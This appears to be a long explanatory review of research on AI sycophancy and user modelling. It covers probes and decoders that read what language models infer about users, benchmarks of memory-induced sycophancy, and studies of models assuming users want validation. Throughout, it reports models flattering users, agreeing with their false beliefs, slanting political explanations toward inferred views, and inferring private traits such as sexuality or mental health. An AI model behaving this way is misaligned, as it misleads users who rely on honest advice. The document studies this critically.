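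People may instead accept welcome answers and check surprising ones. If they check surprising answers sufficiently more often, the best policy becomes sycophantic for at least some answers, and the AI might tell the baker 140. She is less likely to check an answer close to her opinion, and checking hurts an unreliable source. To remove this incentive, she would have to check good news as often as bad, which takes time and goes against habit. The argument is purely theoretical, and Cheng and Reshidi do not show that any company has trained its models this way. But it suggests that sycophancy could arise even if nobody rewarded agreement.

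### When chatbot advice stays glossy

Much of the advice people seek from chatbots is like a product whose flaws stay hidden long after it is bought. A baker who gets a flattering review of her plans may not learn for a year that the street has too few customers. Even then she may blame the rent or the weather, and she will never see how things would have gone with an honest review. Someone who asks whether to apologise after a quarrel may never learn whether an apology would have saved the friendship. Someone who gets a flattering answer to a moral question may never see any evidence that it was wrong.

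When users can quickly spot a wrong answer, a provider that wants to keep them has good reason to use what it knows about them to get the answer right. If a program doesn't run, the user finds out within a minute and comes back with the error message. People also tend to notice a wrong sum in a budget or a wrong opening time for a shop soon. But a program can work in every demonstration and still have a security hole that nobody finds for years.

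Sycophancy seems to vary by subject in roughly this way. Cheng and Reshidi cite one study in which models adopted a user's wrong answer more often on international law than on elementary mathematics, and another that found more sycophancy on questions of opinion than on questions with an objective answer. The excessive praise from Claude described earlier was also far more common on moral reasoning than on chemistry. This pattern fits the glossiness account but does not establish it, because the subjects also differ in how much the models know about them and how personal the questions are.

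The timing of the reward also matters. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, the platform earns money for as long as the user keeps buying, so it loses future sales if bad news arrives early. A rater who scores a reply straight after reading it gives the whole reward before any bad news can arrive. *Position* (2026), which calls for language models optimised for people's well-being, makes a similar point about replies that affirm the user, which tend to score well in short-horizon evaluations. If raters do not run the code they are judging, they can miss even a fault that would show up within a minute. Feedback given in hindsight would bring the reward closer to the later verdict in the three-reply example.

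A chatbot also differs from a shop because it can write many versions of a reply until one suits a particular user, whereas a shopping platform has to find an existing product that is glossy for her. The reasoning behind the result about adding products still applies, since more candidate replies give a system that selects for appeal more chances to find a bad one that pleases her. The result itself does not strictly apply, because it concerns a fixed set of products whose gloss the platform cannot change.

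Regular users learn something about a chatbot's general reliability, which gives its provider a reason to make it accurate. But they learn mostly from questions whose answers they can check. If the assistant has fixed the baker's spreadsheet ten times, she has good reason to trust it with the next one. She may also trust it about her business plan, where she has no such evidence.

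## What do language models infer about their users, and is it represented inside them?

The baker never tells her assistant that she dreads criticism, so the assistant would have to infer this before it could exploit it. Language models infer a good deal about people from their writing, and researchers can partly read and edit these inferences inside the models. The evidence is much stronger for traits such as gender than for wants and fears.

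### Why predicting text rewards inferring the author

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in very large amounts of text. What comes next depends partly on who is writing, so a model that picks up clues about the author predicts better. If *a* stands for a kind of author, the probability of the next word is

P(word | text so far) = Σₐ P(a | text so far) × P(word | text so far, a)

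Suppose British writers follow "I took the" with "lift" 90% of the time, and American writers do so 5% of the time. If 30% of the writers are British and the text so far gives no clue to the author's nationality, "lift" has a probability of about 31%. If the author has already written "colour", the chance that they are British might rise to 98%, which would make the probability of "lift" about 88%. A model can learn to adjust its predictions this way without anyone labelling the authors by nationality.

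But the model doesn't need to represent nationality. It could learn only that "lift" is more common in texts that contain "colour", and in this example it would make the same predictions. So measuring what a model can guess about people doesn't show whether it has a user model or only a large store of word associations.

### What models can infer from text

An early test, *Language Models Model Us* (2024), gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo about 300 words from each of several hundred dating profiles and asked it about the people who wrote them. The researchers first removed profiles containing words that revealed the writer's gender. They compared the model with a baseline that used only how common each answer was among the writers. The Brier score in the table measures how far the stated probabilities were from the truth, from 0 (perfect) to 2 (certain and wrong).

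| Trait | Baseline accuracy | GPT-3.5 accuracy | Baseline Brier score | GPT-3.5 Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 50.4% | 86% | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| Education | 55.6% | 79% | 0.58 | 0.27 |
| Ethnicity | 60.2% | 82% | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| Age (up to 30, or over) | 53.2% | 66% | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Sexuality | 93% | 67% | 0.29 | 0.42 |

The model did badly on sexuality because it underestimated how many authors were straight. About 93% were, and the model got a third of its answers wrong, so it must have mislabelled at least a quarter of all the authors as gay or bisexual when they were straight. On age, it guessed right more often than the baseline but was overconfident. When the researchers corrected its probabilities statistically, its Brier scores improved to 0.18 for sexuality and 0.31 for age, both better than the baseline, so it had evidently picked up some information about these traits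 from the essays too.

Staab and colleagues had run similar experiments on Reddit posts in 2023. *Language Models Model Us* reports that they found larger models consistently better at inferring personal characteristics, although the dating-profile test found no clear difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo. Researchers have since also studied personality. *Evaluating Personal Information Output from Conversational Interactions in Generative AI Systems* (2026) cites a study by Peters and Matz in which language models predicted personality from social media posts about as accurately as models built for that purpose. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) reports that others have extended this to free-form conversations with chatbots, using the "Big Five" personality traits, which include extraversion and conscientiousness.

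People often tell chatbots private things. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) tested how well a model could infer personal attributes from 240 synthetic conversations about mental health. The model inferred an average of nine attributes per conversation. Its first guess was right 76.5% of the time, and at least one of its three guesses was right 94.3% of the time. First guesses were right more often for demographic and economic attributes (80.4%) than for mental health attributes (74.6%). These rates cover only the 43% of possible attributes that the model inferred, and synthetic conversations may contain clearer clues than real ones.

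### What assistants now have to go on

GPT-3.5 was given only the essay, but assistants now often keep notes from earlier conversations and have access to their users' files and accounts. *User awareness in frontier models* (Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) describes several such sources of information. Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code, includes a logged-in user's email address in the text the model receives and can store facts about the user in memory files. OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents, asks for the user's name and other details when it starts up. An agent may also find its user's identity in personal files or in the settings of Git, a tool that records changes to code.

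A model given a user's name can draw on what it learned about that person in training. When Zhong and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the names and professional backgrounds of famous users, it recalled specific public achievements for 61% to 71% of them. The baker probably isn't recognisable in the training data, so an assistant would depend on her messages, files and stored notes.

Stored notes can also multiply mistakes. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) reports a pilot in which models kept a written profile of a user over eight rounds of conversation. GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.1 started from three facts and ended with more than 120 inferred attributes. The models that accumulated attributes fastest, which included Claude Opus 4.6, dropped at most 5% of them from one round to the next, while two smaller models dropped 70% to 82%. The pilot used only two invented users, and its instructions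 told the models to retain what they had already written, so the totals are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use. The differences between models are more informative because all the models had the same instructions. An assistant that never discards a guess could still treat the baker as a nervous beginner years after she had opened three shops.

A model's writing doesn't reliably show what it has inferred about its user, which is one reason to examine its internal computation. Zhong and colleagues found that many models behave slightly differently towards a prominent AI researcher, while the newest Claude and GPT models mention the user in less than 3% of the reasoning they write.

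### How a linear probe works

A language model processes text in layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every word or part of a word, and the next layer transforms that list. In a typical small model, the list has 4,096 numbers. No single number has an obvious meaning, but a pattern across many of them may correspond to a trait of the user.

Linear probes look for such patterns. The idea comes from neuroscience, as *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) explains, where researchers train simple classifiers to tell from brain scans what a person is seeing or thinking about. A brain scan averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons at each point, whereas researchers can record every activation in a language model exactly. To build a probe for gender, they:

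1. collect conversations with users whose gender they know;
2. run each conversation through the model, without changing the model, and save the activations *h* from one layer at one point in the text;
3. find weights *w* and a constant *b* for which σ(w·h + b) comes as close as possible to 1 for women and 0 for men, where σ, the logistic function, turns any number into a probability;
4. test the result on conversations that played no part in step 3.

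With only two activations, the weights might be (2, −1) and the constant 0. A conversation with activations (1.5, 0.5) then scores 2 × 1.5 − 0.5 = 2.5, which σ converts to a 92% probability that the user is a woman.

Researchers can also use the weights as a direction for steering the model. Subtracting (2, −1) from these activations gives (−0.5, 1.5), for which the probe's output is 8%. The researchers then run the model from the edited activations and check whether its replies change. If the replies don't change, the probe may have found information that the model contains but does not use.

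### The dashboard study

In 2024, Yida Chen and colleagues in a Harvard University group led by Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg applied this method to chatbot users. Very few real conversations come with reliable facts about the user, so they had a language model play users with particular traits. They then trained probes on the activations of Llama-2-Chat, an open model from Meta. *Language Models Model Us* gives the accuracy of their best probes as 98% for age, 94% for gender, 96% for education and 97% for socioeconomic status.

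The group also built a dashboard that displayed the probes' readings next to the chat, and 19 people tried it. The probes' average accuracy rose from about 55% early in a conversation to about 80% later on. Both figures are well below those for invented users, and they may be distorted because people who can see what a system has inferred about them may change how they write. Participants could also correct the readings, and the software then edited the model's activations to match. Many valued seeing the readings, which helped them notice biased replies and feel more in control.

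In a talk on this work, Viégas (2024) asked whether the probes had found "a world model or a word model". Given the message "I own a Rolls-Royce car!", the probe for socioeconomic status classifies the user as wealthy. The model may have inferred that a rich person is writing, or the probe may only have picked up the association between "Rolls-Royce" and wealth.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, tested the second possibility by predicting the same labels from the words of the conversations alone, without looking inside the model. A simple classifier that counted short sequences of words or characters was right 92% to 98% of the time. The published probes scored 94% to 98%, no better than could be due to chance. Garg measures what a probe adds beyond such a baseline by

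U = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

where the floor is the score from the words alone and the ceiling is the best possible score. If a probe scores 96%, the floor is 95% and the ceiling 100%, it has recovered only a fifth of what remained to be found.

Garg concludes that these accuracies neither establish nor rule out an internal representation of the user. The language model playing the users had written conversations that revealed their traits, so a probe had almost no room to improve on the word-counting classifier. A harder test is to train a probe on one kind of text and use it on another, where the same wording is less likely to help. In Garg's analysis, probes for whether a statement is true reached 97% accuracy on such a test, while the word-counting classifier fell to 49%, about chance.

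The Harvard group's 2025 follow-up, *What Kind of User Are You?* (Chen, Wu and colleagues), applied gender probes trained only on invented conversations to comments by Reddit users who had stated their gender. The probes were right 89.5% of the time. This is better evidence than the original scores, although the probes may be detecting differences in wording between women and men that are common to Reddit and the invented chats.

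### Do models use what they represent?

Everything in a model's activations comes from the text it has read, so an accurate probe may show only that information from the text is still present at the layer being probed. To find out whether the model uses that information, Chen and colleagues used causal mediation analysis, which tests whether a cause works through a particular intermediate step. They measured how a user's traits affect the activations, then edited the activations and measured how the replies changed.

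They repeated the edits on 120 user requests in several open models. Editing the representation of a trait had the same effects on the replies as stating the trait in the conversation. When they gradually raised the user's apparent socioeconomic status, the model suggested increasingly expensive items. Word associations in the prompt can't explain this, because the prompt stayed the same.

The analysis covers gender, age, education and socioeconomic status. The researchers originally included non-binary users, but dropped the category after they found non-binary gender confused with sexual orientation in both the invented conversations and the resulting probes. Steering shows that shifting the model's activations along a certain direction can change its replies. It does not show that the model has a separate, well-organised description of the user, and an edit to one trait may affect others.

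### Beliefs revealed by behaviour

A further problem with training a probe on people's true traits is that the model may be wrong about them. If an assistant takes the baker for an experienced restaurateur, its replies will depend on that mistake. Choi and colleagues, at the AI research organisation Transluce, therefore try to predict what they call the model's revealed belief, the assumption about the user that its replies imply. For example, if they ask the model where to renew a driver's licence and it suggests an office in Tokyo, its reply implies that the user lives in Japan.

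They find a revealed belief by adding questions like this to a conversation and sampling several replies. A second language model, GPT-4.1-mini, judges which value of the attribute each reply assumes, if any, and they average its probabilities. To build training data, they write hidden instructions that state or hint at a fact about the user, such as how often the user exercises, then add a user question to which that fact is relevant. They keep only cases in which the model's reply fits the fact and the fact made that answer more likely. Without the second condition, a model that assumes by default that users are American would appear to have inferred a user's nationality.

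This procedure left 78,964 examples for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and 109,514 for the 70-billion-parameter version. (Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and their count roughly measures a model's size.) The researchers then trained a decoder, which starts as a copy of the model it examines. It takes in the model's activations and a plain-English question, such as "What does the model think the user's nationality is?", and learns to answer according to the revealed belief. It receives activations only from the user's question, so it cannot read the hidden instruction directly.

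Choi and colleagues test a decoder for consistency and control. It is consistent if its answers match the model's revealed beliefs. It gives control if editing the activations until the decoder's answer changes also changes the model's behaviour to match.

To test the decoder's consistency on real people, the researchers used PRISM, a collection of conversations whose participants also answered a survey about themselves. The decoder for the smaller Llama model identified participants' gender correctly 61% of the time, compared with 56% when the researchers asked the model directly. It agreed with the model's revealed belief 73% of the time, and predicted that belief better than a linear probe trained on participants' true gender. The decoder therefore matched the model's assumption about a user's gender more often than the user's actual gender, which makes it suited to studying the model's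 behaviour.

The 61% accuracy also shows how little the smaller model inferred from ordinary conversations, compared with its very high scores on invented ones. For the larger Llama model, the decoder identified gender correctly 47% of the time, while the model answered direct questions correctly 26% or 6% of the time, depending on their form. The decoder did poorly too, but the gap suggests that asking a more capable model what it has inferred may be less reliable.

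In the control test, a decoder that used activations from a single middle layer identified attributes about as well as one that used every layer. But when the researchers used the single-layer decoder to edit the activations, the decoder's output changed and the model's behaviour hardly did. With the all-layer decoder, the behaviour usually changed too. An accurate probe has therefore not necessarily found the part of the computation that affects the model's behaviour.

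The researchers also tested the decoder on edits chosen without its help. They identified neurons that influenced whether the model treated a user as being from France (14 neurons), India (26) or South Korea (8). Increasing these neurons' activations made the model more likely to place the user in the corresponding country, and the decoder's answers closely tracked this change, although its training had included no such edits. Transluce later published a more general method in *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025), which trains a similar assistant to predict a model's behaviour from its activations.

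Revealed beliefs depend on the request used to elicit them. When Choi and colleagues asked the smaller Llama model to write a story about the user, the main character was almost always female, whatever the conversation had been about. Asking for a Wikipedia-style summary of the user's life or an obituary worked reasonably well for gender. They found no request that worked for other attributes in the real conversations, or for the larger model.

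### Politics, emotions and aims

A person's beliefs, feelings and wants matter most for flattery and manipulation. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied 13 user attributes in three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The attributes included political orientation, emotional state, trust in AI, and whether the user is looking for the truth, for confirmation or for help in persuading someone.

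Their method requires no facts about real users. They show a model a conversation, ask it multiple-choice questions about the user, and record the probability it gives each answer. They then compress the model's activations from the conversation into 128 numbers and add these to the activations of a second copy of the model, which has not seen the conversation. Training adjusts the compression until the second copy gives nearly the same answers as the original. If training succeeds, the 128 numbers must contain what the original inferred about the user, at least on the topics the questions cover.

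The researchers could then edit these numbers to change the model's answers about the user, for example from "left" to "right" in politics. In Llama 3.1 8B, this changed 78% of the answers about the target attribute, compared with 21% for ordinary steering and 13% for a random edit of the same size. But the edits also changed answers about the other 12 attributes 37% of the time on average. They could change the model's other replies too, including the sex of a story's hero and whether the model refused a harmful request.

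Holmov and colleagues also found that probes trained on artificial clues about the user can do much worse on natural conversations. As some earlier studies had done, they trained probes on messages that opened with an explicit or stereotypical statement about the user, such as "I am a nurse from Leeds". On new messages of the same kind, the probes for Llama scored 0.99, on a scale where 1 is perfect and every possible answer counts equally. On natural conversations they scored only 0.43, and the other two models showed similar drops. Probes trained on natural conversations scored about 0.7 on both kinds of text. Part of the drop may come from a change in what counted as correct, which was the stated trait in the artificial messages and the model's own guess in the natural ones.

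When a conversation contains few clues about the user, the models assume a default one. Averaged over the conversations in the study, all three models represented the user as male, European, middle-income, apolitical, emotionally neutral and well-meaning. They were highly confident only that the user was well-meaning. Only a small part of what they represented distinguished one user from another.

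These results show that small models have editable internal states corresponding to what they will say about a user's politics or mood. The study did not compare the models' answers with the users' own, so it does not show whether the models are right. Answers to multiple-choice questions may also differ from the assumptions behind ordinary replies, as they sometimes did when Choi and colleagues asked the smaller Llama model about users' gender.

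### Evidence from larger models

Most of this research uses small open models because researchers outside the companies can't see the activations of models like Claude or GPT, but Anthropic has published some evidence on its own models. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. A description gets a higher reward the closer the reconstruction is to the original. The method doesn't require researchers to decide in advance which traits to look for.

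They applied the method to Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. The descriptions included user traits implied by the context, such as gender and occupation, and became more informative as training went on.

The method also revealed a model's mistaken inference about a user. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case it replied in Russian, and the descriptions showed that it had represented the user as a native Russian speaker well before it replied. The message mentioned vodka, but signs of Russian appeared before that word, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They traced the behaviour to training data that paired questions translated into English with answers left in their original languages.

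But the descriptions often include invented details, such as the name of a book that the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more reliable than specific claims, and that claims were more likely to be true if they recurred across neighbouring words. A single mention that the baker is afraid of her bank manager would therefore be weak evidence of what the model had inferred.

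No list of traits is likely to include everything an assistant might use. The emotional states in Holmov and colleagues' study, for example, include stress and excitement but not pride in a business plan or fear of hearing that it is bad. *Language Models Model Us* proposes a measure that needs no list: a model understands a person to the extent that what they say does not surprise it. For a message of n words, the average surprise is

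−(1/n) Σᵢ log P(wordᵢ | everything before it)

This figure would fall as a model learned more about the baker, including beliefs and wishes nobody had thought to ask about. It would also fall as the model picked up her spelling and favourite phrases, so a low figure alone wouldn't show whether the model had learned what she hoped to hear.

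## Does a more accurate picture of the user make a model more sycophantic?

Suppose the assistant calls the baker's weak plan impressive. It may have correctly inferred from her messages that she is proud of the plan and hopes for praise, or it may have mistaken a request to check her numbers for a request for comfort. If flattery comes from reading people well, a better user model will make it worse, and developers might want to withhold some of what they know about users from the assistant. If it comes from misreading them, a better user model should help reduce it. The assistant may also praise everybody's plan, in which case its picture of her hardly matters.

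There is evidence for each explanation, but much of it concerns different kinds of sycophancy.

### Political slant follows accurate inference

The clearest evidence that accuracy matters comes from a study by Jain and colleagues. They gave 38 students at US colleges a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini and asked them to use it for two weeks for anything they would normally ask an AI in writing. The students sent an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then added each student's conversations to the prompt before new questions and compared the replies with those the same model gave without the conversations.

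To measure perspective sycophancy, the researchers had GPT-4.1 Mini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 explain one possible government policy on each of ten topics, such as abortion, immigration and taxes. The students saw two explanations for each topic in random order, one written with their conversations as context and one without. They rated how closely each explanation reflected their own politics, from 1 (very dissimilar) to 4 (very similar). The models also guessed each student's political views, and the student rated the guess's accuracy from −2 to +2, with 0 if the model declined to guess.

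Leaving out the terms for topic, gender and political leaning, the analysis was

rating = baseline + β₁ · context + β₂ · context · understanding

where "context" is 1 if the model had the conversations and 0 if not, and "understanding" is the accuracy rating. The conversations alone made no significant difference (β₁). But each extra point of understanding went with a rise of 0.20 in Claude's rating and 0.12 in GPT-4.1 Mini's (β₂). When a model read a student's politics very accurately, its explanations were therefore 0.40 or 0.24 points closer to the student's views than when it could not read them at all.

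The same students supplied both ratings, and the analysis does not adjust for how generously each student rates, so some of the association could come from students who gave high marks to everything. The result is still in the expected direction, because a model needs some idea of someone's politics to slant an explanation towards them. If it guesses wrong, it will slant the explanation away from them.

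### Flattering advice and memory profiles

The results for agreement sycophancy look quite different. The researchers used ten personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, all from posts where the forum had decided the poster was in the wrong. Five models gave advice on these conflicts. A judge model classified a reply as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong. The judge model agreed with the majority of human annotators 81.5% of the time.

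Some replies had the student's conversations as context. Others had a memory profile (a summary of the student based on those conversations) and an instruction to personalise the reply. The table shows the share of sycophantic replies without any context and the change in percentage points with each kind of context.

| Model | No context | With conversations | With memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
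| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | not significant |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |

A profile contains less information about a student than the conversations it summarises, yet in three models it had a much larger effect, so more knowledge of the user cannot explain the difference. Jain and colleagues suspect that the instruction to personalise mattered more than the details. They also asked Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini to describe each student's personality, and the accuracy of these descriptions had no significant link to agreement sycophancy. With only 38 students, the study could have missed a modest link, but accuracy might not matter here because "You did nothing wrong" flatters almost anyone who asks whether they were wrong.

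GPT-5.1, the newest of the five models, became no more sycophantic with either kind of context, so the effect is not inevitable.

### Do the details have to be right?

Three of the models also became more agreeable after reading text that had nothing to do with any real user. Jain and colleagues built this text from ChatGPT-generated conversations about factual questions and writing tasks, and matched its length to that of the students' own conversations. Agreement sycophancy rose by 5 percentage points in GPT-4.1 Mini, 9 in Gemini and 15 in Llama. Gemini's rise was most of the 12 points seen with real conversations, but only a fifth of the rise seen with a memory profile. Llama's figure is less reliable because the researchers had to exclude the 55% of artificial contexts after which the model produced gibberish.

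Two larger studies suggest that extra text does not generally have this effect. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) tested 14 models on 3,298 messages written to tempt a model into agreeing with an invented user. It counted agreement as a failure only if the user's claim needed correction or qualification. A profile of the user placed directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points, while long analytical text lowered it slightly. But a conversation with a different invented person also raised it, even though its details did not match the user.

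Kelley and Riedl (2026) found a similar result in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*. They created 500 personas with randomly chosen traits, such as age, education and personality, and compared replies written with and without a persona. In one test, a model made an argument and the user answered only "I strongly disagree". A judge model then picked the reply that was more open to the user's position. If personas had no effect, the judge would pick the persona reply 50% of the time. With Alibaba's Qwen3 235B, the judge picked it 84.5% of the time when the model was given a full persona in the first person, and 83.5% when it was given only demographic details. When neutral text replaced the persona, the rate was exactly 50%.

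A person's age and job had almost as much effect as a full description, though they are very weak evidence of whether that person is right about biofuels or would like a debating partner to give way. Across the nine models in the study, personas rated as preferring validation received more open replies than others, so the models also adjusted to what the description implied about the user. Most of the increase seems to come from having a particular person to address, and a smaller part from judging correctly what that person is like.

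The artificial conversations in the student study may have worked in a similar way, because they showed an assistant obliging a series of users, which analytical text does not do. This is a guess, and the studies also used different models and measures.

### The assistant's role

Personal details can also make a model less likely to go along with its user. Kelley and Riedl separated a reply's emotional tone from its substance, and found that personas affected tone consistently, while their effect on substance varied. The table shows how often, averaged over nine models, the judge saw more of each quality in the reply written with a persona, where 50% means no effect.

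| Quality of the reply | Personal advice | Moral judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional validation | 65.8% | 63.8% |
| Hedging and deference | 70.0% | 68.3% |
| Acceptance of the user's framing | 26.8% | 50.9% |

When people asked for advice, replies written with a persona were warmer and more hesitant, but they challenged the user's description of the problem much more often. When users asked for a verdict on their behaviour, the persona did not change how the models assigned blame. In debates, the persona made replies more open to the user's opinion 70.4% of the time.

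Kelley and Riedl's explanation is that personal details strengthen whatever the role calls for. Knowing someone can help an adviser offer a different diagnosis, but it gives a friend more reason to avoid disagreement. If the baker complains that her staff are lazy, an assistant told that she avoids confrontation might ask whether she has ever told them what she expects. That would be a useful challenge if the description were accurate. But the researchers attached personas to questions at random, so in some cases the model may have just blamed the problem on whatever traits the persona happened to have.

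An assistant's role can also change during a conversation. The baker's assistant starts as an adviser, but once she argues with its review, it is in something like a debate. Kelley and Riedl simulated ten rounds of pushback with Qwen3 235B playing both sides. Being given the challenger's persona did not make the model abandon its position significantly more often. It gave way more often when the challenger used that persona to argue from personal experience, but in that case the arguments had changed too. On factual exam questions, personalisation did not systematically increase sycophancy.

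### When a memory is right about the user and wrong about the world

Memory can also lead to factual errors when it accurately records a user's false belief. *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who once said that their school taught them the Great Wall is visible from space. Later the user asks neutrally whether it is. The memory is correct about the user, but a model that treats it as evidence about the wall will get the answer wrong.

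Memory systems are programs that save facts from old conversations and retrieve them when they seem relevant. On questions with an objective answer, the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash was right 74% of the time without memory and between 56% and 63% of the time with one of the seven systems tested. The share of answers that agreed with the misleading memory rose from 19% to between 32% and 43%. Better retrieval wouldn't have solved the problem, because in three of the systems, tested with the smaller model Qwen3-8B, about 61% of all errors came after the system had already found the relevant memory.

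*Memadapter* (2026) isolates the effect more clearly by testing only cases, drawn from three benchmarks, in which the memory was accurate and highly relevant to the task. Adding the memory still cut accuracy from 96.0% to 77.3%. Of the answers that were right without the memory, 19.4% became wrong with it, and all of these changed to what the memory suggested.

These benchmarks consist of cases designed to mislead, so their failure rates do not show how often memory misleads people in practice. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a median failure rate of 97.8% for memory-induced sycophancy across 18 models, with GPT-5.2 lowest at 59%. But its test cases came from a search that kept whatever made models fail, and a model failed a case if any of three replies was sycophantic. Still, failures were substantially less common with memory switched off, so the memories caused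 many of them.

*PersistBench* also measures how well models use what they know about a user, with 100 cases in which a good answer depends on a stored memory. Models that failed fewer of these cases tended to be slightly more sycophantic, but the correlation between the two failure rates was weak (−0.25). The older GPT-4o failed to make full use of the helpful memories in 53% of cases and Claude Opus 4.5 in only 2%, yet their sycophancy rates were almost the same (88% and 87.5%). Most models failed nearly every sycophancy case, so the benchmark could not have revealed a strong relationship even if there were one.

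Withholding memories can make a model less sycophantic, but it can also make the model far more likely to miss helpful information. When Pulipaka and colleagues passed on only memories that closely resembled the question, average sycophancy failures fell from 88% to 14%, but failures to use a helpful memory rose from 20% to 97%. When a second language model chose which memories to pass on, sycophancy hardly changed, probably because a memory of what the user believes about a topic looks relevant to a question about it. *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs* (2026) reports better results from selective filtering, which reduced sycophancy on factual questions in every model tested and preserved much more accuracy than removing all memories did.

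Telling a model to be careful has similar drawbacks. Xiang and colleagues instructed DeepSeek-V4-Flash to use memory only when appropriate. With the full conversation history available, this raised its accuracy by 31.6 percentage points when memory conflicted with evidence. On tasks that called for personalisation, it lowered accuracy by 13 to 21 points. Asking "Are you sure?" generally made matters worse, and the model tended to return to the answer its memory had suggested.

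A user profile can also make a model less accurate on questions whose answers don't depend on the user. In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) rewrote standard reasoning questions as conversational requests and tested 13 models with a user profile, retrieved memories, both or neither. The profile alone consistently reduced accuracy the most.

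Nearly all of this research sends questions through companies' APIs and imitates memory by adding text to the prompt. Consumer products may behave differently. In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) sent the same prompts to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek through both the APIs and the consumer versions, starting a fresh conversation each time. The consumer versions were generally more sycophantic, but DeepSeek sided with whichever party to a conflict was asking 43% of the time in its consumer version and 82.3% of the time through the API. Studies of memory may therefore misjudge how sycophantic the products are, and in most cases they probably underestimate it.

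### Mistaken assumptions about what users want

The argument that models flatter because they misread people comes mainly from Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026). In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, they hypothesize that models overestimate how often people want reassurance and underestimate how often they want information.

The researchers first prompted models to state their assumptions about the user. In an open-ended version, they gave a model a message and had it list its three most likely guesses about the user's state of mind, with a probability for each. For messages about personal problems, "seeking validation" was the most common two-word phrase in these guesses. For a sample of ordinary chats, the most common phrases were about creative writing.

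In a structured version, the model scored nine assumptions about the user from 0 to 1. The researchers expected six to be associated with more sycophancy: that the user wants validation, emotional support, companionship or a sense of belonging, that the user is right, and that the user knows more about the situation than the model does. They expected the other three, that the user wants information, practical help or objectivity, to be associated with less.

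Since a model's writing is an unreliable guide to what it has inferred, the researchers also trained linear probes to predict the scores from the activations of two Llama 3 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Each probe gave them a direction v in which the score for one assumption rises. They then steered the model's activations h along that direction while it wrote its reply:

h_steered = h + αv

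A positive α strengthens the assumption and a negative α weakens it. For values of α from −4 to 4, a judge model rated three kinds of social sycophancy on a scale from 1 to 5.

- Validation, or affirming the user's feelings and perspective, increased as they strengthened the assumptions they had linked to sycophancy. It decreased as they strengthened the assumptions that the user wanted information or practical help.
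- Indirectness, or hedging where a clear statement would be better, also increased with the assumptions linked to sycophancy. Assuming that the user wanted information or practical help had no significant effect on it.
- Framing, or accepting a questionable premise, decreased when the model assumed that the user wanted information or practical help, but only slightly.

Surprisingly, steering a model towards the assumption that the user wanted objectivity made its replies more indirect. Cheng and colleagues suggest that a less "objective" reply is more opinionated and therefore more direct. A model may have learned to associate objectivity with giving both sides, which doesn't help a baker who wants to know whether her customer numbers are realistic.

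Steering the assumptions also worked better than steering directly along a "sycophancy" direction. Both methods reduced sycophancy to a comparable degree, but steering along the sycophancy direction could cut the replies' reward-model scores by more than half, while steering the assumptions lowered them by about 10% at most.

Changing the models' assumptions about the user had weak and inconsistent effects on factual errors. Cheng and colleagues used trivia questions that came with a user's wrong guess, and questions based on false beliefs about cancer. Changing what a model assumes about a patient cannot give it medical knowledge it lacks. On the trivia questions, the 70-billion-parameter model became less accurate when they strengthened its assumption that the user knew more than it did.

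As the researchers acknowledge, these directions could also capture the messages' wording, and a model might respond to emotional language with comfort without inferring anything further.

Steering also cannot show whether the assumptions are false. When human annotators rated the best guess from each model's open-ended list, GPT-4o's guesses averaged 4.3 out of 5 for accuracy. The annotators found many of the models' guesses plausible. The claim that the models are mistaken depends on what users want from an AI in particular.

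### What people expect from an AI

Cheng and colleagues had one group of crowdworkers imagine asking an AI a question and say what kind of support they would mainly expect. Another group judged what kind of support the person asking was mainly seeking from other people. Both groups could choose information, reassurance or emotional comfort.

For 50 posts from the Reddit forum about personal conflicts, 68% of the answers about humans named reassurance or comfort, compared with 54% of the answers about an AI. For questions the researchers wrote to hint at a wish for validation, the figures were 94% and 58%. The models' scores for validation-seeking averaged more than 0.72 on these messages. The proposed explanation is that models learned from conversations between people, in which a question like "Did I do something wrong?" is often a request for comfort, and did not adjust to what people expect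 from a machine.

The comparison is slightly flawed because one group said what they would expect from an AI, while the other said what an asker was seeking. A person can want comfort without expecting a computer to provide it. A further test matched the wording more closely by describing the same texts either as messages or as messages to an AI. Annotators again thought that people writing to an AI wanted more information and practical help.

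Even in the AI condition, more than half of the answers named reassurance or comfort. On these figures, the assumption that a user wants validation is right slightly more often than not, but it is a mistake to apply it too widely. The baker might be one of the many exceptions, and her wording would not necessarily reveal it.

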